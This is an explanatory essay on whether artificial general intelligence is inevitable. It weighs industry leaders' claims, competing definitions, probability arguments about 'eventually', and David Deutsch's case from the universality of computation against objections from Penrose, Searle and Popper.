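# Is artificial general intelligence inevitable? The arguments for and against

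## What it means to call AGI inevitable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of human thinking. People disagree about whether one already exists, but many people trying to build it, and many who fear it, say it will come whatever anyone decides. This belief gives an executive a reason to build AGI before a rival does, and gives a minister a reason to prepare for AGI but little reason to forbid it.

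Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, summed up the claim in 2019 when he told the journalist Cade Metz that "Technology happens because it is possible." He was paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. Metz reported the remark in a New York Times profile that the NZ Herald (2023) also carried. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email emerged in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and is reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Musk reasoned similarly in July 2023, when he was starting his own AI company. He said that AGI looked set to happen, so one could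 only be a spectator or a participant, and that spectators have little influence (Fortune, 2023).

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues the case at more length in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation, and that its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". He argues that if one company held back, others would get there nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies did, authoritarian countries would carry on. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wants hard global limits on AI, disagrees in *Keep the Future Human* and calls inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate".

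In his remark to Metz, Altman concludes that AGI will be built because it is possible. The more common reply, that someone else will build it anyway, reaches the same conclusion from competitors' motives. Neither argument includes a date or a definition of AGI.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

The term "artificial general intelligence" is older than the companies that now use it. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997, in a paper on military automation that hardly anyone noticed. About five years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, proposed it anew as the title of a book by researchers who wanted a name for the field's original ambition. Hu Zhe recounts both episodes in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese commentary on why the industry cannot agree about AGI.

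Definitions have multiplied since. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted by Jack Caporal in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is narrower than the full range of human thinking because it covers only paid work, but it is also more demanding because the machine has to beat people at it. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes tests of machine reasoning, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Ethan Mollick sets a lower bar in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asking only that an AI match most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He notes that this leaves out the physical world, dealings with other people and most actual jobs. The physicist David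 Deutsch uses the term to mean a being that can create explanations.

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best humans in almost all intellectual work. Public debate often confuses this idea with AGI. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, George Musser separates the two by treating generality and level of ability as different dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models could barely construct an argument, but they were general because people could ask them about anything. Ben Goertzel, an early adopter of the term AGI, tells Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point" on the scale, which is why he and his colleagues always expected machines to pass it.

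The lack of an agreed definition of AGI became a practical problem in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, whose hardware OpenAI had used to train the model, announced that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*). Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (AGI Society, 2026) makes the same criticism and adds that researchers have never agreed on a test that either man could have used.

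The best independent evidence came from ARC Prize, which tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the aim by experiment, and untrained members of the public can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the results depended heavily on the software that connected the model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with a plain interface, where it carried forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with an interface that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. With the second interface, at its highest reasoning setting, it also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This surprised the testers, who had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines.

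ARC Prize nevertheless wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It reasoned, fairly, that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of what people do has neither.

Other verdicts on whether AGI has arrived largely follow each speaker's definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser that AGI came with language models; he and Peter Norvig said so in print in 2023. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, denies that today's systems qualify, arguing that a truly intelligent machine would learn more from far less data. Mollick judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a later model, to be "almost" AGI by his own limited standard. In November 2026 Musk went further and declared that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that no car could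 yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most seventeen-year-olds learn in about twenty hours. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports the exchange. Hu argues that the dispute over AGI proves it has not arrived, since its arrival would end the dispute. That conclusion seems hasty, because people who define AGI differently will go on disagreeing however capable the machines become.

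Whether AGI is inevitable depends heavily on how it is defined. If Agüera y Arcas is right, AGI has already happened and nobody can now prevent it, though it does not follow that nobody could have prevented it. If AGI means the full range of human thinking, as it does from here on, then ARC Prize's caution is the better guide and the question remains open. An argument can also go wrong by switching from AGI to superintelligence partway through. Even if Astra is evidence that AGI is here or nearly here, it does not show that superintelligence is bound to follow. Astra is general but in some respects still weaker than people, and the claim that a machine will outclass everybody needs a separate argument.

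### Five conditions

Anyone who calls AGI inevitable, and means it as a guide to what people should do, asserts five things:

1. AGI is physically possible.
2. People can find out how to build it at a cost they can bear.
3. Someone able to build it tries.
4. Nobody stops them for good.
5. It happens by a stated date.

Each item on the list can be true without the next one being true. A crewed voyage to another star breaks no known law of physics, but nobody knows how to pay for one. In 1972, Americans knew how to land people on the Moon and could afford to, but nobody went back for the next fifty years.

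Most arguments for inevitability establish one or two of the five. A proof that a computer can do whatever a brain does would show that AGI is physically possible, but not that anyone could find the right program or pay for the machine to run it on. Large expected profits make it likely that someone will try to build AGI, but they don't affect whether it is physically possible. They affect whether governments will step in only indirectly, since they pay for lobbying but also attract regulators. In his remark to Metz, Altman goes from what is possible to what will happen without addressing the steps between.

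Amodei argues for more parts of the inevitability claim than most. He thinks people can find out how to build powerful AI because the recipe is simple, and that someone will try because it has economic and military value. He also thinks nobody will stop them, both because of that value and because he sees no way to enforce a halt on authoritarian states. This is the weakest part of his case. A few lines later, he recommends slowing those same states by several years by denying them chips and chip-making equipment. If that would work, outsiders do have some means of holding back a determined builder. He may still be right that such measures can only delay AI and never stop it, but that is a claim about how long they would last, and he does not argue for it.

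The inevitability claim requires all five conditions to hold, so it is less probable than any one of them. Suppose someone is 90% confident of the first condition, and 90% confident of each later one if the earlier ones hold. The probability of all five is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so a person can find every step of the case convincing and still be committed to a conclusion that is only slightly more likely than not.

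"Inevitable" also means more than "very likely". It is all but certain that the bakers of Paris will open their shops tomorrow, though any of them could choose not to. That forecast is a prediction about what people will choose. To call an outcome inevitable is to claim that it would happen even if they chose differently. When Musk or Altman says that AGI is going to happen, the evidence offered is mostly that many capable people, usually including the speaker, want to build it. This supports a high probability, but it does not show that those people have no choice.

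### "Some day" and "within n years"

Many people who call AGI inevitable don't say by when. In *On Inevitability*, the software engineer Fernando Borretti (2026) regards this omission as the source of much of the confusion. He is writing about superintelligence, but the point applies equally to AGI. Without a date, "inevitable" covers the whole future of humanity, and over so long a period almost anything will happen. Human extinction is inevitable in that sense too, if only because of thermodynamics. Leaving out the date also lets a speaker argue that we should build superintelligence today because people are unlikely to be the cleverest things in the universe a million years from now. Borretti compares this to reasoning that, since I am going to die some day, I might as well die today.

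The inference from "it will happen eventually" to "we may as well do it now" fails because the date matters, and may be most of what people care about. People who live before AGI arrives will have had their lives even if it does eventually arrive. Later builders may also know things that earlier ones do not, such as how to keep the machine under control. Someone who thinks AGI would be a blessing can argue that delay postpones its benefits, which is a perfectly good reason for haste. But that reason depends on the benefits of AGI, and would be just as good if AGI were easy to prevent.

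Borretti proposes to replace "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. To call AGI inevitable within n years is to say that it will exist by then whatever people choose. One can examine the claim that "AGI is 5-inevitable", and a forecaster can at least estimate the probability that AGI will arrive within five years. The argument that "someone else will build it anyway" also needs a time frame. If the nearest rival is six months behind, a company that holds back delays AGI by about six months, and its restraint may well seem pointless. If the nearest rival is thirty years behind, the same restraint delays AGI by about thirty years, and the argument does little to excuse building it now, even though someone else would eventually do so.

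Borretti denies that superintelligence is inevitable within any short period, because so few organisations could build it. He counts two companies at the frontier, both in one city, drawing on the same small pool of researchers and spending hundreds of billions of dollars to make slight progress. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks. His count is probably too low, since Axios notes that Google and Meta, as well as Anthropic, announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's release. Even so, four or five companies with enormous, highly visible data centres are much easier for a government to stop than a lone programmer with a laptop. Borretti shows that governments could stop the work soon if they chose to. They may not, so a low n may still be correct as a forecast, even though it is false as a statement of what must happen.

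### The arithmetic of "eventually"

The undated claim can hold even if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given year. Let the yearly chance of arrival be the probability that someone builds AGI in a given year if nobody has built it before, and suppose it is always 5%. The probability that AGI has not arrived is then 0.95 after one year, 0.95 × 0.95 after two, and 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, after ten. So the chance that it arrives within ten years is about 40%. Within a century it is over 99%, and it approaches certainty as the years go on.

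Suppose instead that the chance starts at 5% and shrinks by a tenth each year, to 4.5%, then 4.05%. This might happen because the easy discoveries come first, or because each year of restraint makes the next one easier to keep up. The difference between the two cases is small at first but becomes large over time.

| Time allowed | Yearly chance stays at 5% | Yearly chance starts at 5% and shrinks by a tenth each year |
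|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 40% | 28% |
| 50 years | 92% | 40% |
| 100 years | 99.4% | 40% |
| For ever | 100% | 40% |

In the shrinking case, nearly all the probability of arrival falls within the first fifty years. After that, the yearly chance is so small that even infinitely many more years add almost nothing. The probability that anyone ever builds AGI stays just under 40%, even though AGI never becomes impossible and is never decisively banned.

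The general rule is that eventual arrival is certain only if the yearly chances, added up for ever, grow without limit. (The one exception is trivial: a year in which the chance is 100%.) Write the yearly chances as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. The probability that AGI has not arrived after n years is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Since 1 − p is never greater than e⁻ᵖ, this product is at most e raised to the power −(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ). If the sum grows without limit, the product falls to zero and AGI is certain to arrive. If the sum levels off at a finite value, then from some year onwards the remaining chances add up to less than one. The probability of arrival after that year cannot exceed their total, so there is some chance that AGI never arrives. In the shrinking example, the chances add up to 0.05 ÷ 0.1, or one half, so the probability of arrival had to be below 50%.

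Borretti's remark that almost anything will happen in a long enough future needs the same correction. A long future makes an event certain only if the chance of it happening in each period does not shrink too quickly.

A sum that grows without limit may still grow extremely slowly. If the yearly chance of AGI arriving is 5% in the first year, half of 5% in the second, a third of 5% in the third, and so on, the chances add up to infinity, so AGI is certain to arrive eventually. Yet the probability that it arrives within a century is only about 23%, and the probability that it has arrived doesn't reach 50% for more than half a million years. A claim that AGI is inevitable in this sense could therefore be true and still be useless to a government.

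Doubt about whether AGI can ever arrive has a similar effect to a shrinking yearly chance. Imagine an observer who thinks there is a 20% chance that something permanently blocks AGI, and who otherwise expects a steady 5% chance of arrival each year. She can give AGI at most an 80% chance of arriving, however far ahead she looks. If fifty years pass without AGI, she should raise her estimate that a block exists from 20% to about 76%, and put the chance of arrival in the following year at roughly 1.2%. She could be certain of eventual arrival only if she were certain from the start that no such block exists.

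To call AGI eventually inevitable is therefore to claim that no lasting obstacle will arise. AGI might prove physically impossible, or cost more than any society can pay. People might lose interest in it, or die out before they finish. Governments might forbid it and keep forbidding it. Only the last of these is a policy. For a ban to prevent AGI for good, its chance of collapsing each year must shrink fast enough that the sum of those yearly chances levels off. A ban with a constant 1% chance of collapsing each year will eventually collapse, though it has about even odds of lasting 69 years.

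## Deutsch's argument from the universality of computation

One thing that would prevent AGI for ever is a law of physics that forbids it. David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computers, argues that no such law exists. He does not rely on the performance of any existing machine, so his argument would be just as good if nobody had ever tried to build an AI. It has five steps:

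1. A universal computer is a machine that, given the right program and enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Physics permits such machines.
2. A universal computer can simulate every finite physical system.
3. The human brain is a finite physical system.
4. So there is a program that would make a universal computer do whatever a brain does.
5. Brains do the full range of human thinking, so a computer running that program would be an AGI. AGI is therefore possible.

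Deutsch made this argument for the general public in an essay published in abridged form by the Oxford Martin School (2012). He writes that "AGI must be possible" because a program on a general-purpose computer can imitate, to any level of detail, whatever the laws of physics make objects do, "provided it is given enough time and memory". The argument depends mostly on the claim about simulating physical systems, which Deutsch added to the work of earlier theorists.

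### Universal computers

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing imagined a kind of machine that works on a strip of paper divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol in one square, looks up a rule, writes a symbol, moves one square left or right and perhaps changes its internal setting. Each machine has its own list of rules, so one might add numbers and another might sort them.

Turing then showed that one machine could simulate any of the others. Its strip begins with a coded description of another machine, M, followed by M's input. The universal machine reads M's rules from the strip and carries them out one at a time. The Long Now Foundation's *Life, Intelligence, Consciousness* quotes Turing's description of it as "a single machine which can be used to compute any computable sequence". A laptop does the same thing when it runs a spreadsheet and then a chess program.

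Even a universal machine cannot answer every question. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will finish or run for ever, and Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every program. This limit matters later because some people think that it does not apply to human minds.

The ability to compute sequences of symbols is different from the ability to imitate physical objects, and neither follows from the other. In *The Mathematicians' Misconception*, his Dirac Medal talk, Deutsch (2018) illustrates the difference with the Analytical Engine, a programmable calculator that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century but never built. Babbage saw that it could work out any arithmetical function that a machine can compute. Deutsch suspects that Babbage's colleague Ada Lovelace also understood that it could represent anything in the physical world, since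 she imagined it producing music and playing chess. Mathematics alone cannot show whether a machine that handles numbers can also imitate a thunderstorm or a brain, because the answer depends on how thunderstorms and brains behave.

### The physical Church-Turing principle

Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church conjectured that a machine like Turing's could compute everything that people would naturally regard as computable. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), Deutsch replaced this conjecture with a claim about physics. According to his physical Church-Turing principle, a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate "every finitely realizable physical system".

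Deutsch defined both parts of the claim precisely. A computer perfectly simulates a system if some program makes it impossible to tell the two apart by preparing inputs and measuring outputs. The computer operates by finite means if only a finite part of it moves at each step, the movement depends only on a finite part, and the rule for the movement can be written in a finite space.

The classical physics of Newton and Maxwell violates the principle. A classical pendulum can hang at any angle in a continuous range, whereas a Turing machine's inputs are finite strings of symbols. Both sets are infinite, but there are more angles than strings, because any way of pairing them one to one leaves some angles unmatched. A Turing machine can therefore only approximate a classical pendulum. But the real world obeys quantum theory, and Deutsch described a computer that does too. Each element of its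 memory can be in state 0, state 1 or a combination of the two.

He then argued that this universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any system with a finite number of distinguishable states. The proof uses the third law of thermodynamics, under which no finite process can cool anything to absolute zero. Deutsch reasoned from this that nobody can completely isolate a real system from its surroundings, so small random disturbances always affect how it changes.

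Each way a system can change can be represented as a point in a space with many dimensions. Because real systems are disturbed by their surroundings, their points lie inside a region of this space, never on its edge. The quantum computer can reproduce points as close as one likes to any of these, including several that surround the point for the system being simulated. If it picks among those surrounding points at random with the right probabilities, the average result matches the system exactly. A perfectly isolated system would be on the edge, where no set of points could surround it, so the computer could only come very close.

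In 1985 Deutsch showed that quantum theory, together with the third law, is compatible with the principle. But he wrote that the question of whether every finite system in nature obeys it "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better. He found some support in the theory of black holes, which implies that a region with a limited surface area has only a finite number of distinguishable states. This limit matters because the general rules of quantum theory do not by themselves exclude a system with infinitely many states whose behaviour no computer could follow.

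His later statements are bolder. In his 2018 talk, Deutsch says that he "proved Turing's conjecture from quantum theory". In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, readers of the web forum LessWrong quote a similar line from the full version of his 2012 essay. The referee of the 1985 paper had objected that Turing was writing about mathematical intuition, not nature. Robin Gandy, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, stood up after one of Deutsch's lectures and said he had never heard "such a load of rubbish".

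That dispute is about what Turing meant, and only the physical version matters for AGI. It is questionable to call that version proved, because a proof from quantum theory is only as secure as quantum theory, and Deutsch says in the same talk that quantum theory "won’t be the final theory in physics".

This weakens the argument less than it seems to. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, yet engineers still use Newton's to plan most space flights, because the two give almost the same answers unless gravity is very strong or speeds are very high. Any successor to quantum theory will likewise have to agree with it wherever experiments have confirmed it, and physicists have tested it thoroughly at the temperatures and energies of a living brain. The premise that the brain is a finite physical system also looks safe. People who believe an immaterial soul does the thinking will reject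 it, but neuroscientists have found no sign of one.

### "Given enough time and memory"

Deutsch's proof is about a quantum computer, but people are now trying to build AGI on computers that aren't quantum. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a post on a philosophy blog, finds it odd that he credits Babbage and Turing with the idea. Deutsch answers that the two kinds of machine can compute exactly the same functions of whole numbers and differ only in speed. With pencil, paper and enough time, anyone could multiply tables of numbers to work out what a quantum computer will do.

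The difference in speed can be enormous. An exact description of one two-state quantum particle takes two numbers, and each additional particle doubles the total. To simulate 50 particles this way, an ordinary computer has to store 2⁵⁰ numbers, or about 1.1 quadrillion. At 16 bytes each, they fill about 18 petabytes, the storage of 18,000 one-terabyte laptops. A human brain has something like 10²⁶ atoms, but simulating even 300 particles this way would take about 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

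Turing's machine has unlimited tape, and in 1985 Deutsch also treated memory as effectively unlimited, but real computers have finite memory. If the only way to get AGI from an ordinary computer were to track every particle in a brain exactly, nobody could ever do it in this universe, even though the program would exist in principle.

A large quantum computer would avoid the problem. Its parts obey the same quantum rules as the particles it simulates, so the memory it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of particles. Nobody has built one remotely large enough to simulate a brain.

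Thinking probably doesn't depend on such fine detail. Meteorologists forecast rain without tracking molecules, and a program might reproduce what neurons do, as in whole brain emulation, or do the same thinking by a different method. Deutsch takes this view. In *The beginning of infinity*, a podcast interview published by the software company Sana in September 2025, he said that brains, chess engines and language models are all equivalent as hardware and differ only in their programs. He is probably right, but this is a judgement about how brains work. It doesn't follow from universality, which would still be true if thinking depended on every particle.

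Deutsch's argument shows that a program for general intelligence exists, but someone still has to find it. A program that prints next year's winning lottery numbers exists in the same sense. It is one line long and a beginner could write it, but only if she knew the numbers.

In the LessWrong discussion, one reader suggests that a machine could make scientific discoveries, though inefficiently, by generating random hypotheses and testing them against data. Another reader compares this to a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves. The comparison is apt because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of only 1,000 bits, and any useful program is far longer. Deutsch's argument does not provide a faster way to search.

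### Could a brain do what no program can?

Conscious Entities doubts that a description in terms of atoms captures everything. No list of atomic arrangements covers all possible vehicles or games, because people define these things by their purposes. This is true, but a simulation does not need such a list. A program that reproduced everything a particular brain does would also reproduce its ability to recognise a game.

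The blogger then argues that recognition cannot follow rules, because one would first have to recognise the things the rules apply to, which would take more rules, and so on without end. A reader replies that the regress stops at something hardwired in the brain. Image-recognition software shows how this can happen, since it starts with arithmetic on the brightness of pixels, which doesn't require recognising them first.

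A more famous objection starts from a theorem in logic that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It applies to any system of axioms and rules that is free of contradiction, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and simple enough for a machine to check its proofs. Every such system contains true statements about numbers that cannot be proved within it. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas concluded in 1961 that minds are not machines. He argued that for any machine offered as a model of the mind, a mathematician can find a statement that the machine cannot prove and yet see that it is true.

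The physicist Roger Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later restated it in terms of the halting problem. Suppose a program A checks other programs and reports that one will run forever only when this is true. Suppose also that a program K runs A on K itself, and stops if and only if A reports that K will run forever. If A reported this, K would stop and the report would be false. Since A never gives a false report, it never reports this, and K runs forever. Anyone who follows this reasoning knows that K will never stop, but A can never report it. Penrose concluded that mathematical understanding goes beyond any program that people could know to be reliable.

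The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made to the Gödel version in 1960, is that the mathematician has not outdone the machine. A program can work out, as she can, that *if* A is never wrong, then K runs for ever. To know that K does run for ever, she would have to establish that A is never wrong. If A were a program equivalent to her own mathematical ability, perhaps billions of lines long, it is hard to see how she could.

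Such a program would probably not be reliable anyway. Mathematicians sometimes publish false proofs, and Deutsch told Sana that there is no limit to how large people's errors can be. A program that imitated a fallible mathematician would make mistakes too, and Gödel's theorem does not rule out a program that makes mistakes and asserts everything the mathematician asserts. Most logicians and philosophers who have studied the argument from Gödel's theorem reject it for reasons like these.

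Penrose also needs some physical process by which brains outdo computers, and he finds none in known physics. He proposes that a future theory uniting quantum mechanics with gravity will include a process that no computer can simulate, and that brains use it. Deutsch left this possibility open in his 1985 paper, where he says there would be nothing contradictory about a physical system that computed more than a Turing machine can. Penrose had read a draft of that paper and submitted it to the Royal Society on Deutsch's behalf.

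By 2012 he was more dismissive. In the abridged essay he says that he and most researchers in his field do not find it plausible that the brain's abilities come from unknown physics, but he leaves out the reasons. Physicists usually object that the delicate quantum states involved would not last long enough in warm, wet tissue to affect thought. Penrose disputes this, though no experiment has shown a brain doing anything that a computer could not simulate.

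Even if Penrose is right, AGI may still be possible. Deutsch pointed out that if the behaviour of some physical system depended on a function that no Turing machine can compute, people could in principle use that system to compute the function. Engineers who understood the new physics could then build such a system into a machine. Penrose's view, if correct, would rule out AGI on present kinds of computer, and AGI would require a revolution in physics.

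### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle accepted for the sake of argument that a computer could simulate a brain perfectly, but denied that it would therefore have a mind. In his best-known example, from 1980, a man who cannot read Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following English rules about which characters to copy. Native speakers find his answers entirely acceptable, but he doesn't know what they mean. Searle thought that a computer running a program is always in this man's position.

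A reader of Conscious Entities similarly points out that computers can simulate the water cycle without getting wet and stars without glowing, and asks why a computer that simulates thinking should actually think.

In the 2012 essay, Deutsch replies to a different argument of Searle's. Searle had noted that people once compared the mind to steam engines and then to telegraph systems, and he suggested that the computer was just another metaphor. Deutsch argues that the universality of computation is not a metaphor, because it follows from the known laws of physics. This answers the point about metaphors but not the one about the water cycle, because a simulation of rain is still dry even if it follows the known laws of physics.

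A better reply is that simulating some things produces the real thing. A simulated calculator gives correct sums, a simulated chess player can beat a human opponent, and a valid proof written by a simulated mathematician is still a valid proof. A simulated storm, by contrast, doesn't make anyone wet. AGI is like the calculator in this respect, so long as people judge it by its results. Searle may be right that such a machine would understand and feel nothing, but it would still design the same bridge and win the same lawsuit.

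*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* also treats whether AI could be conscious as a separate question from whether it could be intelligent. According to the paper, researchers cannot settle the first question because they do not agree on what consciousness requires. Deutsch, however, told Sana that he would be very surprised if creativity, consciousness and free will turned out to be independent of one another, but that nobody will be able to tell until someone has a theory of them. If they do occur together, a working AGI would be conscious, and Searle would be wrong about that machine.

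### From possible to inevitable

Deutsch has also made the stronger claim that AGI is inevitable. On 4 March, probably in 2020, he spoke by video link to a discussion group at Trinity College, Cambridge. The philosopher Huw Price sent round an announcement with Deutsch's talking points, which began: "AGI is inevitable but very hard and there's no sign of its being imminent." The organisers' page for the recording, Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, has the same sentence. The sentence gives no date for AGI and no reason to think it inevitable.

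The most likely reason is Deutsch's principle, from his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, that people can achieve anything the laws of physics do not forbid if they have the right knowledge. He argues that if this were false, the laws of physics would allow some change that nobody could ever bring about, whatever they knew. This permanent failure would be a testable regularity in nature. Regularities have explanations, he argues, so some law of nature would have to explain this one. But then the laws of physics would forbid the change after all. Every conceivable change is therefore either forbidden or achievable. The Innovation Show's *The Beginning of Infinity*, a podcast page about the book, concludes that physics sets no upper limit on what people can eventually understand and control.

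If this is right, and no law of physics forbids AGI, then people with the right knowledge could build it. The principle does not imply that anyone will ever have that knowledge, or would use it if they did.

Deutsch argues that anything the laws of physics allow is achievable with the right knowledge. This principle cannot imply that AGI is inevitable, because it applies equally to outcomes that exclude each other. The laws of physics allow a future in which people build AGI by 2100. As far as anyone knows, they also allow one in which people flourish for a million years and never build it. Either future is achievable according to Deutsch's principle, but they cannot both happen.

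In *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (Deutsch and Rees, 2015), a debate with the astrophysicist Martin Rees, Deutsch holds that all problems come from a lack of knowledge, while Rees is optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics. Rees's position makes sense only if people may fail to do what they are able to do.

Deutsch does not think that the growth of knowledge is inevitable. When Joel Hellermark, Sana's founder, asked him whether it was, he replied "Definitely not". He said that people can make errors of any size, including destroying their entire culture. He thinks that every creative society before the Enlightenment destroyed itself by obstructing its own ability to solve problems. Yet in the same conversation he said that AGI is a kind of program that "will be made one day". He believes that AGI requires a major new discovery, and it is hard to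 see how that discovery could be inevitable if the growth of knowledge is not.

### Popper's argument against predicting history

The tension is sharper because Deutsch builds on the philosophy of Karl Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, Popper attacked the idea that history follows laws that allow people to predict its course. One of his targets was the Marxist belief that socialism was inevitable. His main argument is short:

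1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The claim about knowledge needs the most support. Popper argued that people cannot know today what they will discover only tomorrow. Anyone who had predicted the full theory of relativity in 1850 would already have discovered it.

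In the Sana interview, Deutsch agreed with Gustav Söderström of Spotify that nobody can predict humanity because nobody knows what knowledge people will create. He later added that he could not predict humanity even one year ahead. In the 2012 essay, he wrote that a single idea might be all that stands between people and AGI, but that it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. Anyone who calls AGI inevitable is therefore predicting that somebody will have that idea.

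A sensible objection is that Popper's argument applies only to the content of a discovery. People can expect a discovery without knowing what it will be, as drug companies do when they budget for medicines nobody has invented yet. But drug companies can rely on a long record of similar discoveries, and even that gives them only probabilities. Deutsch cannot appeal to a record of progress towards AGI because he thinks there has been none. He even regards language models, which he finds useful, as progress in almost the opposite direction. He told Sana that he would like to see enough of a theory to estimate whether AGI will take a long or a short time.

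### A conditional reading

Deutsch's statements are more consistent with each other if he means that AGI is inevitable as long as progress continues, a condition he leaves unstated. Popper's argument leaves room for such a claim, since he expressly allowed some predictions about society, such as economists' predictions of what would happen under certain conditions.

Deutsch's forecast for the distant future is also conditional. He told Sana that if humanity survives for a million years and does not become a static society, his term for one that suppresses new ideas, it will have spread through the galaxy as a combination of biological and artificial intelligence. If it does become static, it will almost certainly be extinct. On this reading, he can say without contradiction that AGI is inevitable and that the growth of knowledge is not, because the first claim assumes that knowledge keeps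 growing.

The conditional claim still needs its own argument, because progress could continue forever without including every possible achievement, just as someone could count even numbers forever without reaching seven. A civilisation might keep improving its medicine, mathematics and government while refusing to build AGI because it thought the machines too dangerous. If that refusal grew steadily harder to reverse, the yearly chance of someone building AGI could shrink so fast that it might never happen.

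Deutsch could reply that a society cannot close off one line of inquiry without stifling others, and will become static if it tries. This is plausible for a ban on thinking about how minds work, since the same ideas might matter to psychology, education and medicine, but less plausible for a ban on building a particular kind of machine. For example, many countries have strictly limited experiments on human beings for decades, and their medical knowledge has continued to grow.

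## Deutsch on what an AGI would be, and why he rejects superintelligence

Deutsch thinks an AGI would be a person, which for him makes a ban on building one different from a ban on a dangerous experiment. He counts as a person any being that can create explanations, whether it runs on neurons or silicon. He also thinks people are universal explainers, able to create and understand any explanation that any being could. He concludes that no machine will ever be as far above people as people are above insects. Although he calls AGI inevitable, he thinks superintelligence, as many people imagine it, will never exist.

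### Conjecture and criticism

Deutsch takes his account of thinking from Popper, who argued that people never derive theories directly from observations. They guess, which Popper called conjecture, and then look for faults in the guess, which he called criticism. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, a 2019 essay for an anthology about AI, Deutsch argues that even prehistoric people did this when they learned to make fire by watching someone else. The fire-maker cuts a groove in wood and puts dry kindling in it. An onlooker who blindly copied the movements would fail with the first piece of wood that had a different shape. She has to guess what each action is for and correct the guess when it turns out wrong.

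Bayesian updating is a rule for shifting confidence between hypotheses as evidence comes in. Deutsch objects that it can only adjust or choose among existing hypotheses and cannot create new ones. He uses the word "thinking" only for processes that create explanations, and to him an AGI is a program that thinks in this sense.

This definition is close to the usual one, since Deutsch wrote in 2012 that a program lacking even one characteristic human ability would not qualify. But he adds that every thinking being, natural or artificial, must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way. Popper described how people create knowledge, but it takes a further argument to show that nothing could create it differently.

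### Fixed goals and rewards

Developers train most AI systems by choosing a measurable objective and adjusting the program until it scores well. Deutsch thinks they will have to give up this method to build an AGI. His example is chess, where every position has a finite tree of possible continuations that is far too big to search completely. According to Deutsch, every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 came from confining the search more narrowly to branches likely to lead to a win.

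That works well when the goal never changes. An AGI, however, could decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or invent a new game. Deutsch regards goals as ideas like any others, which a thinker creates and revises. On this view, training a program so that it can pursue only one goal removes the ability that would make it an AGI.

He gave another example in a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, published by the podcaster Joseph Walker as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. If someone in 1900 had built a machine to find new ways of generating electricity, and had restricted it to ideas that seemed relevant, it could never have invented nuclear power, because nobody then would have thought the properties of the uranium atom were relevant.

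Pinker accepted that such a machine would need unrestricted knowledge, but asked why it would need unrestricted goals. Deutsch answered that it would need values to choose between steam, chemical and solar power, and that it must be able to change those values. But those are choices of means, and a doctor can consider any treatment while still wanting to cure the patient.

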